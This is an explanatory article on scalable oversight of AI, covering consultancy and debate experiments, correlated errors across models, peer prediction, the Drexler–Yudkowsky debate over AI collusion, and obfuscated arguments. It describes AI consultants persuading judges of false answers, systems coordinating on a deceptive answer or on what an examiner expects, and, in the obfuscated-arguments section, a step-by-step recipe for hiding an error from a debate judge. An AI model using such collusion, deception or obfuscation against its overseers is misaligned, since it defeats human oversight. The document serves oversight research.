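Researchers have also tested whether a person can find the truth by questioning a single AI system, a set-up called *consultancy*. The AI consultant argues for an answer that is right half the time, and a judge who knows less decides whether to believe it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that consultancy stands in for the usual way of training AI systems on human ratings, which may reward persuasive answers even when they are false.

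Early experiments asked judges questions about stories they could not read. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired university debaters to argue about the stories and quote from them. They found that judges did better with a debate than with a single consultant. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges. In both studies, debaters could quote from the story, which gave the judge some solid evidence.

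Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges had either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. In each session, a judge gave a first opinion, questioned a GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final opinion. Separating the 448 sessions by whether the consultant was arguing for the truth reveals what the questioning did:

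| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| All sessions | 448 | 61% | 60% |

The consultant was almost equally persuasive whether it argued for the true or the false answer, so the judges gained nothing overall. When the consultant argued for the false answer, judges who had started out right were still right at the end only 49% of the time. In a separate set of debates between two GPT-4o systems, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%.

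Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer model as the consultant in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific developments that few people know well. Human judges were right 51% of the time before consultancy and 49% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Judges who read a debate improved from 41% to 58%, although they started lower and so had more room to improve.

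These experiments suggest that a doctor may struggle to catch a dishonest adviser through ordinary conversation. But the consultants remembered everything the judges had said, and the conversations were short. None of the judges could question saved copies, so the results don't show how well cross-examination would work.

### More explanation can make a weak judge worse

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaced the human judges with AI models and used problems in code, logic and mathematics. The consultants chose their own answers, so the wrong ones were ordinary mistakes. In one version the judge saw only the consultant's solution, and in another the consultant also had several turns to explain it.

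They did the same with debates in which a second model, the critic, read the solution and decided whether to agree. The judge saw either just the solution and the critic's opening statement or a full debate with rebuttals. These were the results in mathematics:

| Stronger model / judge | Solution only | With further explanation | Solution and critic's opening | With rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
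| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge who accepts every answer gets a low score even if most are right. For example, if 60.8% are right, accepting them all gives an accuracy of 0.608 but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

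Further explanation from the consultant lowered the judge's score for all three pairs of models in mathematics. In code and logic, it changed the score by less than 0.05. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts of the less capable models and found that longer consultancies led the judge to accept many more wrong answers.

Rebuttals didn't help in debates either. The full debate scored higher than the opening statements alone in four of the eight combinations of model and subject, and lower in the other four. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first opinion, which often gave the judge a concrete reason to reject a wrong solution, such as a test case on which the code failed.

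This study measures the value of further explanation more than the value of drilling down, because its judges didn't ask their own questions. The judges also seem to have relied too much on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the gap. The judge and critic always came from the same family of models, so they may also have made the same mistakes.

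## Comparing the answers of independent systems

A doctor who distrusts one AI system can ask another the same question and compare the answers. Copies of the first system share its learned assumptions and tendencies, so the second system should be one that was developed independently.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested something like this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined several oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple mechanism that shows people an answer only if all the oracles agree. He expected this to reduce the risk of manipulation only slightly. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary, also lists his point that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differ from its users'.

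### Drexler's conditions

The engineer Eric Drexler was more optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any single one, provided the systems don't collude on a deceptive answer. He listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* added limits on communication.

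| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The lie works even if some systems don't join | One honest system ruins the lie |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, and some opposed objectives |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that all the systems can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others |
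| Every system knows these circumstances | The systems know little about each other's situation |

Drexler thinks designers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposals improve the answers, and varied critics catch bad ones. A fixed model applied to each new problem also has no memory of earlier problems.

The doctor might use systems from three companies, one trained mainly on trial reports, another on hospital records and the third on chemistry. Two would recommend a treatment, and the third would look for patients whom that treatment might harm. None of them could see the others' replies or leave notes for a later session.

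### Would capable systems coordinate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such arrangements would hold. Suppose 20 systems are much smarter than their questioners and would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other. He thinks it is hubris to believe people could get them to expose each other. The systems might not need to communicate. Each could simulate the systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People couldn't join such a pact because they can't model the systems well enough.

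Systems with different goals might still collude. For example, two systems might have unrelated uses for the world's resources. If control of those resources is worth 1 to each system and being switched off is worth 0, a coin toss for control is worth 0.5, so both would prefer it to being switched off.

Drexler replied that people should not dismiss a promising approach without something close to a theorem. He agrees with Paul Christiano, who wrote that the case for robust collusion rests on many assumptions that nobody had yet spelled out. Even in the worst case, Drexler argues, a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist could also infer that some are unlike it, including judges and competitors with different knowledge. It should then conclude that a joint deception is risky or infeasible.

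Yudkowsky didn't claim to have a proof. He accepted that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to prevent a disaster caused by stronger ones. Drexler answered that they could design and test defences before the stronger systems arrived. Yudkowsky conceded that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought current training methods give people far too little control over goals to arrange that. He also worried that systems built to catch each other's lies would have to become good at thinking about deception.

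Much of the dispute depends on whether the systems' choices are independent. Suppose a lie fails if one of 20 systems tells the truth, and each system has a 90% chance of joining the lie. If they choose independently, all 20 join about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). If they reason so similarly that they always make the same choice, all 20 join 90% of the time. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep the systems close to the first case, while Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to end up close to the second. Nobody can test this yet on systems as capable as the ones Drexler and Yudkowsky have in mind.

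Systems can also agree on a bad answer for more ordinary reasons than collusion. They may have made the same honest mistake, or each may have separately worked out which answer the examiner would prefer and given it.

### Comparing what the answers imply

Two faithful simplifications of the same facts can differ in wording and emphasis, so matching their sentences would produce many false alarms. It works better to compare what each answer implies about a list of concrete questions:

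1. Write the questions before seeing any answers.
2. Give each simplified answer to a separate reader, who answers the questions from that text alone.
3. Compare the readers' replies, and look first at differences that would change the treatment.

| Question | "It helps about seven in ten; test for the variant first" | "Most patients benefit, but carriers of one gene variant should avoid it" | "It helps most patients" |
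|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help more than half of patients? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What share does it help? | About 70% | More than half | More than half |
| Should patients take a gene test first? | Yes | Yes | No reason to |
| Should a known carrier take it? | Probably not | No | Probably |

The first two answers share few words but lead to the same treatment. The third differs from them on both questions about genes, and a doctor who noticed this would ask why.

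The result depends on which questions are on the list. A doctor who has never heard of the variant won't write the last two, and all three answers will then seem to agree. It may help to ask each system which question would most change the treatment. An honest system that knows about the variant could then add a question about it, even if its own short answer left it out.

A disagreement between different systems is also harder to interpret than one between fresh copies. Two copies presumably have the same beliefs, so if they contradict each other, at least one has probably failed to report what it believes. Two different systems may disagree because their beliefs differ. If the third system had never learned about the variant, "It helps most patients" would be a faithful report of what it believed. The doctor would still learn from the comparison that the variant might matter.

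### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They agree in either case, so

P(right | they agree) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8%.

Independence does most of the work here. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim, and the same algebra applies to the two answerers. If their error rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

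P(both wrong) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

With both error rates at 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Each system is wrong 10% of the time in total, so each is wrong alone 4.5% of the time. That leaves 0.855 for both being right, and

P(right | they agree) = 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.055) = 94.0%.

| Correlation of errors | How often they agree | Right when they agree | First system's errors that the second exposes |
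|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 96.2% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 94.0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 95.5% | 91.9% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an agreed answer is wrong 6% of the time, five times as often as when errors are independent. Further down the table, the systems agree more often, which can look more reassuring, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

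The doctor could estimate the correlation between the systems' errors from questions with known answers. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of those questions if their errors were independent, so agreement on 91% would suggest a correlation of 0.5. But the systems might share more errors on the questions the doctor needs help with, which nobody can check.

### How often models make the same mistakes

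*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

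Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these similarities. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A doctor who used both to get a second opinion would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

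Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, using a different measure. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers.

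Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge the free-text answers of other models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So if the doctor uses a third system to settle a disagreement between two others, it may favour the one whose mistakes are more like its own. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how similar models are when they write free-form explanations.

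Later studies have also found shared errors in newer models and specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and two Claude models also shared wrong answers that each gave consistently when asked repeatedly. That comparison covered only 46 science questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant for the strongest Claude model tested.

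Choosing systems from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that label each claim true or false based on a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so choosing a more accurate second system may help more than choosing one from a different family.

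The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing any right answers. The questioner pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "carriers can safely take the drug" and "carriers cannot safely take the drug", and asks each system about the two claims separately. If both systems accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two systems both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check therefore shows that they share at least six errors. In the other four pairs, at least one system accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and the check can't distinguish these cases from agreement on the truth.

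When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It would reveal almost none in systems that had learned to answer opposite claims consistently.

### Why adding more systems helps so little

If two opinions aren't enough, the doctor could ask nine systems. Their value depends on the average correlation between pairs. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

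*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, nine systems are worth 1.8 independent votes, and no number of systems can be worth more than two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. At that average, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes.

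All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Majority voting was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, and on two other datasets it was less accurate. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

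The average correlation can also hide the case the doctor fears most, in which every system is wrong at once. Take four equally likely questions and two groups of three systems:

| Question | Systems wrong in group 1 | Systems wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both groups, each system is wrong on half the questions and any two are both wrong on a quarter, so the errors of any two systems are uncorrelated. Yet all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in group 1 and on none in group 2.

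*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures how much it matters for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, and a few of the 17 could be mistakes in the answer key. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without a list of options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them, a larger share than in the multiple-choice version. This suggests that shared errors may also be more common in simplified answers, which aren't chosen from a list either.

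### Predicting one system's answers from its summary

A second system can test a simplified answer without being asked for its own opinion. Let A be the answerer and B a different system:

1. A privately answers a list of detailed questions about the drug.
2. A fresh copy of A writes the simplified answer.
3. B reads only the simplified answer and predicts A's detailed replies.

If A's summary is "It helps most patients", B will probably predict that A would give the drug to a carrier. If A privately answered "no", B's wrong prediction shows that the summary left out something important.

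B may already know a lot about the drug, so it could predict A's replies well even from a useless summary. The test therefore needs a baseline, which is how well B predicts the replies before seeing the summary. Suppose B is right about 12 of 20 replies without a summary, 13 with "It helps most patients" and 18 with the advice to test first. The longer version helped B predict six more replies than it could from its own knowledge, and the shorter version helped with only one. B should also know roughly as much as the doctor, because a pharmacology system might pick up hints that the doctor would miss.

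Accuracy doesn't measure how confident B was, so a better score uses the probability B gave to A's actual reply. If the summary raises B's probability for "don't treat carriers" from 0.3 to 0.9, it has conveyed log<sub>2</sub>(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.6 bits about that reply.

Like the level check, this test can't catch an answerer that hides the variant every time, because B will then correctly predict A's detailed replies from "It helps most patients".

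### Peer prediction

Economists face a similar problem when they pay people for opinions that nobody can verify, such as product reviews. Their solution, called peer prediction, rewards each person according to how well their report helps to predict another person's.

In a simple version, two systems examine separate evidence about whether the drug harms carriers. Before they look, harm and no harm are equally likely, and each system's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. If A's evidence points to harm, the chance that B's evidence does too is

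0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If A's evidence points to no harm, the chance that B's evidence points to harm is 0.32. The operator turns A's report into a forecast of B's report, giving "harm" a probability of 0.68 if A reports harm and 0.32 if it doesn't, and penalises A by the squared error of the forecast. Suppose A has seen evidence of harm and B reports honestly. A's expected penalty is 0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68² = 0.218 if it tells the truth and 0.68 × 0.68² + 0.32 × 0.32² = 0.347 if it lies. So A does better by telling the truth, even though the operator never learns whether the drug harms carriers.

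This result holds only if the operator knows the probabilities, the systems do not communicate, and each system's evidence helps predict the other's. Their evidence must also be independent once the truth is fixed, so that they have nothing else in common to coordinate on. Above all, A has a reason to be honest only if it expects B to be honest.

If both systems always report "no harm", the operator still forecasts a 32% chance of "harm", which neither system ever reports, and each system's penalty is only 0.32² = 0.102. They therefore do better by ignoring their evidence than by reporting it. One remedy is to score systems by how often they agree on the same question minus how often they agree on unrelated questions. Suppose the operator asks about many drugs, half of which harm carriers. Two honest systems agree 68% of the time about the same drug and 50% of the time about different drugs,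 for a score of 0.18. Two systems that always report "no harm" agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. Training it with a reward based on peer prediction restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model about one-sixtieth its size calculated the reward.

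An ordinary AI judge that rates answers directly did worse than random guessing when it rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for a doctor who knows much less than the answerers, because the scorer doesn't have to understand the subject as well as they do. But the deceptive models in these tests were trained to lie. If two models have instead separately learned what their examiner likes to hear, they can coordinate on that, which breaks the assumption that they have only the truth to coordinate on.

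### Truth as a meeting point

In a 2020 essay on information that people can't check, Christiano considered the related idea that if two models can't interact but have to tell a consistent story, the truth might be the easiest thing for them to agree on. A model could lie in many ways about why some patients came to harm, such as by blaming their age, their diet or another drug. If two lying models each choose one of the same ten false explanations at random, they match only 10% of the time, while two models that report the same known cause always match.

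Christiano thought this scheme was "pretty unlikely to work", though he hoped that combining it with other methods might help. One reason for doubt is that two systems can give matching answers without telling the truth. If both know their examiner, both can work out what the examiner expects to hear, which in the drug example would be "the harm was random", and say that.

Peer prediction can even reward two systems more for reporting what the examiner expects than for telling the truth. Suppose the examiner expects harm from half of the drugs, rightly or wrongly, and both systems know which half. If both report what the examiner expects, they agree every time about the same drug and half the time about different drugs. They score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest answers. Subtracting the agreement about different drugs stopped them from always saying "no harm", but it doesn't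 stop this strategy, because their answers now vary from drug to drug.

Agreement may therefore be weak evidence of honesty, or even slight evidence against it. Two honest systems with the error rates and correlation used earlier agree 91% of the time, while two that copy the examiner's expectations always agree. If the doctor first thinks both cases are equally likely, seeing the systems agree should lower the probability that they are honest from 50% to 48%.

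To test whether the systems agree because they are honest or because they are giving the answer a grader would expect, the doctor could, for example, tell one that a pharmacologist will grade it and the other that a patients' group will. Honest systems should still agree, while systems that try to please their graders should give different answers wherever the graders expect different things. But a capable system may realize that the story is false. The method also fails if no plausible grader knows about the variant, since every grader would then expect the same wrong answer.

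Questions whose answers the examiner couldn't have predicted are more informative. The doctor can ask each system to name the gene involved, rather than asking whether the harmed patients had anything in common. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so two systems are unlikely to name the same one by chance, and they can't infer which one to name from the examiner's expectations. If both say "none", the doctor has learned little. If both name the same gene, the systems may still have learned the same mistake from the same paper, but the laboratory now knows what to look for in the trial's stored blood samples.

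## Obfuscated arguments: when everyone knows there is an error and no one can find it

Drilling down into a false answer exposes it only if someone can tell which part to question. The doctor usually can't, so debate gives that job to a second AI system that has the same knowledge as the first. But sometimes both systems can recognize that an answer is wrong and neither can find the mistake.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed recursive debates, in which each round narrows the dispute to one part of the previous round. Suppose one debater, Alice, lies about how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also state how many there are in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree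 about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without examining the other possible disputes. Irving and colleagues hoped debate would make it "harder to lie than to refute a lie". It does in this example, because Bob knows the true count for every range and so always knows which half to challenge.

### The physics debates

The puzzles in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges who could reason but didn't know much physics, so it accepted people who got all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

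The target in *Writeup* was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The team set it this high so that honesty would have a clear advantage, not just a small statistical edge. Whenever a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. For example, they added cross-examination to counter ambiguous wording.

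Under the researchers' debate rules, the judge assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a very large argument with an error somewhere inside it, and the researchers had no fix for this trick. In an *obfuscated argument*, a few bad steps are enough to make the conclusion false. Both debaters know that it is false, but neither knows which steps are bad. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

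Barnes and Christiano describe how to build one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would really support your answer and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer. Then defend each of those two statements in the same way.

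The team wrote obfuscated arguments for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits in each argument, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it short of reading every claim. As far as they could tell, they could write one for every physics question they had been studying.

This evidence consists of worked cases, so it doesn't provide a rate. In the AXRP interview, Barnes said that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the trick works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had done so systematically.

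*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is therefore a likely outcome in some settings. The claim has some support, because people came across the trick while trying to win. But a few arguments by people who were looking for weaknesses in the rules can't show how often trained AI systems would do the same.

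### One false claim among 1,024

A small example in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let *F* be a false claim that a debater wants to defend. The symbol ⇒ means "implies", and *X* ⇒ *Y* is false only when *X* is true and *Y* is false. The debater picks some claim *A* that has a 50% chance of being true and asserts two things:

1. *A*
2. *A* ⇒ *F*

Together these imply *F*, so the logic is sound. But *F* is false, so exactly one of them is false. It is the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false.

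For instance, *F* might be "the drug is as safe for carriers as for anyone else". Suppose both debaters have learned from hospital records that the drug harms carriers, but don't know why. The dishonest debater argues that carriers' livers break the drug down at the normal speed, and that if they do, the drug is as safe for carriers as for others. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is wrong but doesn't know enough about the liver to tell which.

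The debater then splits both claims again, using two more claims, *B* and *C*, that are each 50% likely to be true. Claim 1 becomes *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. Claim 2 becomes *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) and (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*). If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each row of the table has a 25% chance of being the real situation:

| What is in fact the case | The only false claim of the four |
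|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

The debater asserts *B* ⇒ *A* rather than *B* so that a true claim always splits into two true claims. If *A* is true, then *B* ⇒ *A* is true whether or not *B* is. Asserting *B* itself would add a second error half the time and make the argument easier to refute.

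After ten rounds of splitting there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 claims, and one of them is false. Checking 100 at random finds it about one time in ten. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and 100 random checks find the false one about one time in 10,000. Each extra level doubles the work of checking the whole argument, but adds only one round to a debate, because a debate follows a single path.

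Drilling down works even worse. The honest debater has to guess which branch contains the error at ten forks in a row, and the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the debate ends at a true claim, and the honest debater could only have told the judge that the claim was 99.9% likely to be true.

The team's rules already let debaters give conditional probabilities, so an honest debater could say that *A* is 50% likely and that, if *A* is true, *A* ⇒ *F* is certainly false. This is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone find the false claim.

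### A number that nobody can factor

Mathematicians can likewise prove that a number has smaller factors without finding any. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 15, 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 isn't prime without identifying its factors, 3 and 5.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two very large primes, has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater says that a test like the one above shows it does, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it.

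At least one of those claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by answering the question for one value of *X* after another. So the honest debater can only say there must be an error somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works, so the judge hears the same objection from both debaters.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas nobody would expect to find the factors even though they exist. Judges could learn to reject arguments of this kind. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof, and Barnes made a similar point in the AXRP interview, saying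 that the proof wouldn't be very long.

The physics arguments worried the researchers more because they looked like honest arguments. Barnes said she might find an argument about mechanics a bit fishy because she knows that arguments about energy are usually simpler, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like. Most judges are in that position with most subjects, as is a doctor who hears an argument about enzymes.

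### Why a true simplification can look the same

An honest answerer could avoid this by giving a short argument that the doctor can check, but often there isn't one. An expert's own reason can be short because it uses concepts that took years to learn, and the expert may trust those concepts because they have worked before, not because of any proof. A layperson needs a different argument made of familiar steps, possibly a far longer one. The expert believes the conclusion but may never have worked through those steps, and may be unable to vouch for each one or spot a mistake in them.

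*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes this gap in terms of computation. Suppose an AI system can justify its answer in 1,000 steps of its own, and each of those steps would expand into 1,000 that a human could judge. The argument written out for humans would have a million steps. Recursive debate seems to avoid most of them. The first debater writes its 1,000 steps, the second picks a wrong one, and the first expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the second debater can't tell which step is wrong, someone has to expand all 1,000, which takes a million steps.

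Knowledge learned from data, such as a rule of thumb drawn from millions of patient records, is especially hard to defend. In the AXRP interview, Barnes said a debater would have to report how accurate the rule was on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to say which figure is wrong. In practice neither debater would have these figures, because a system retains what it learned from the records but not most of the records themselves.

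So a doctor who probes a true answer may see almost the same thing as a doctor who probes a false one:

| | True answer, long argument | False answer, obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic says | "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it" | "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it" |
| One claim checked at random | Correct | Correct 1,023 times in 1,024 |
| 100 claims checked at random | All correct | All correct nine times in ten |

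If the doctor starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, 100 checks that find no error should raise the probability that the answer is true from 50% to only 53%.

Honest arguments in the physics experiments looked like this. In the partly written honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between a debater who was nearly certain and one who was 96% sure. Another honest argument, about three icebergs, already had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached its end. Its author thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular claim.

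### Which checks fail and which survive

Spot checks and drilling down both fail against an obfuscated argument when a single error is enough to make the conclusion wrong. A spot check probably misses the error, and drilling down needs someone who knows where it is. Questioning saved copies doesn't help either. It catches a debater who changes the story to suit the question, but an obfuscated argument can be clear, fixed and consistent but still contain a false claim.

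An independent second system could tell the doctor that the conclusion is wrong. But if it couldn't say why, the doctor would have two systems that disagree and no way to choose between them. It would be better to test the conclusion directly. Comparing the harmed patients' genes with everyone else's would show that the drug isn't safe for carriers, even if no one could find the error in the argument about livers.

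When no such test exists, people can still rely on an argument if somebody writes all of it out and checks every step, but this can take a lot of work. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Robust arguments, which stay correct unless many of their parts are wrong, also survive. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, compare two claims about published papers. In both, the conclusion is true if most of the papers support it, and checking whether a paper is sound and supports it takes human judgement. The numbers below assume 99 papers and an answerer who is lying about the majority:

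| What the answerer says | Papers it must be misreporting | Chance that one random check finds one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | At least 17 of the 66 | 26% | 10 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion | At least 1 of the 50 | 2% | 48 |

The gap grows quickly when each paper's soundness depends on further claims. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with ρ, which is 1 divided by the chance that one well-chosen random check catches a lie. It is about 4 for the first claim and 50 for the second. If an argument has *d* levels, each with sensitivity ρ, finding a false claim takes roughly ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. With three levels, that is 64 questions in the first case and 125,000 in the second.

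They also proved that no protocol can do much better on such an argument if it uses human judgement only as a *black box*, by asking questions and getting answers. In the logic example, each claim depends on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and ten levels require on the order of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 questions. The doctor can't reduce this number much by choosing questions more cleverly. Doing better would require either a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion or some known pattern in human judgements that a protocol could exploit.

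### What kinds of question debate can settle

The original hope for debate was much larger. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can, in theory, settle any question that can be answered with a modest amount of computer memory (the class PSPACE), even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. But the proof relies on debaters with unlimited computing power.

A debate about counting primes depends heavily on that assumption. If the question were how many primes have up to 300 digits, the debate would take only about 1,000 rounds. But Bob would have to know the exact count for each half to see where Alice was lying, and no real system could count that many primes. Irving and colleagues had presented the result only as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

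Barnes and Christiano had hoped that shortcuts would let AI systems do without unlimited computing power. After the experiments, they argued that if the debaters' computing power is limited, people can trust a conclusion only if a debater could write out a complete argument for it that someone could check in a reasonable time. The checker may use random checks and accept a small chance of error. Computer scientists call the class of problems with such arguments MA, after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it using coin flips.

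One reader suggested that each debater write out a detailed argument before the debate, so that the opponent could quote passages and demand support for them. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only for arguments short enough to write down.

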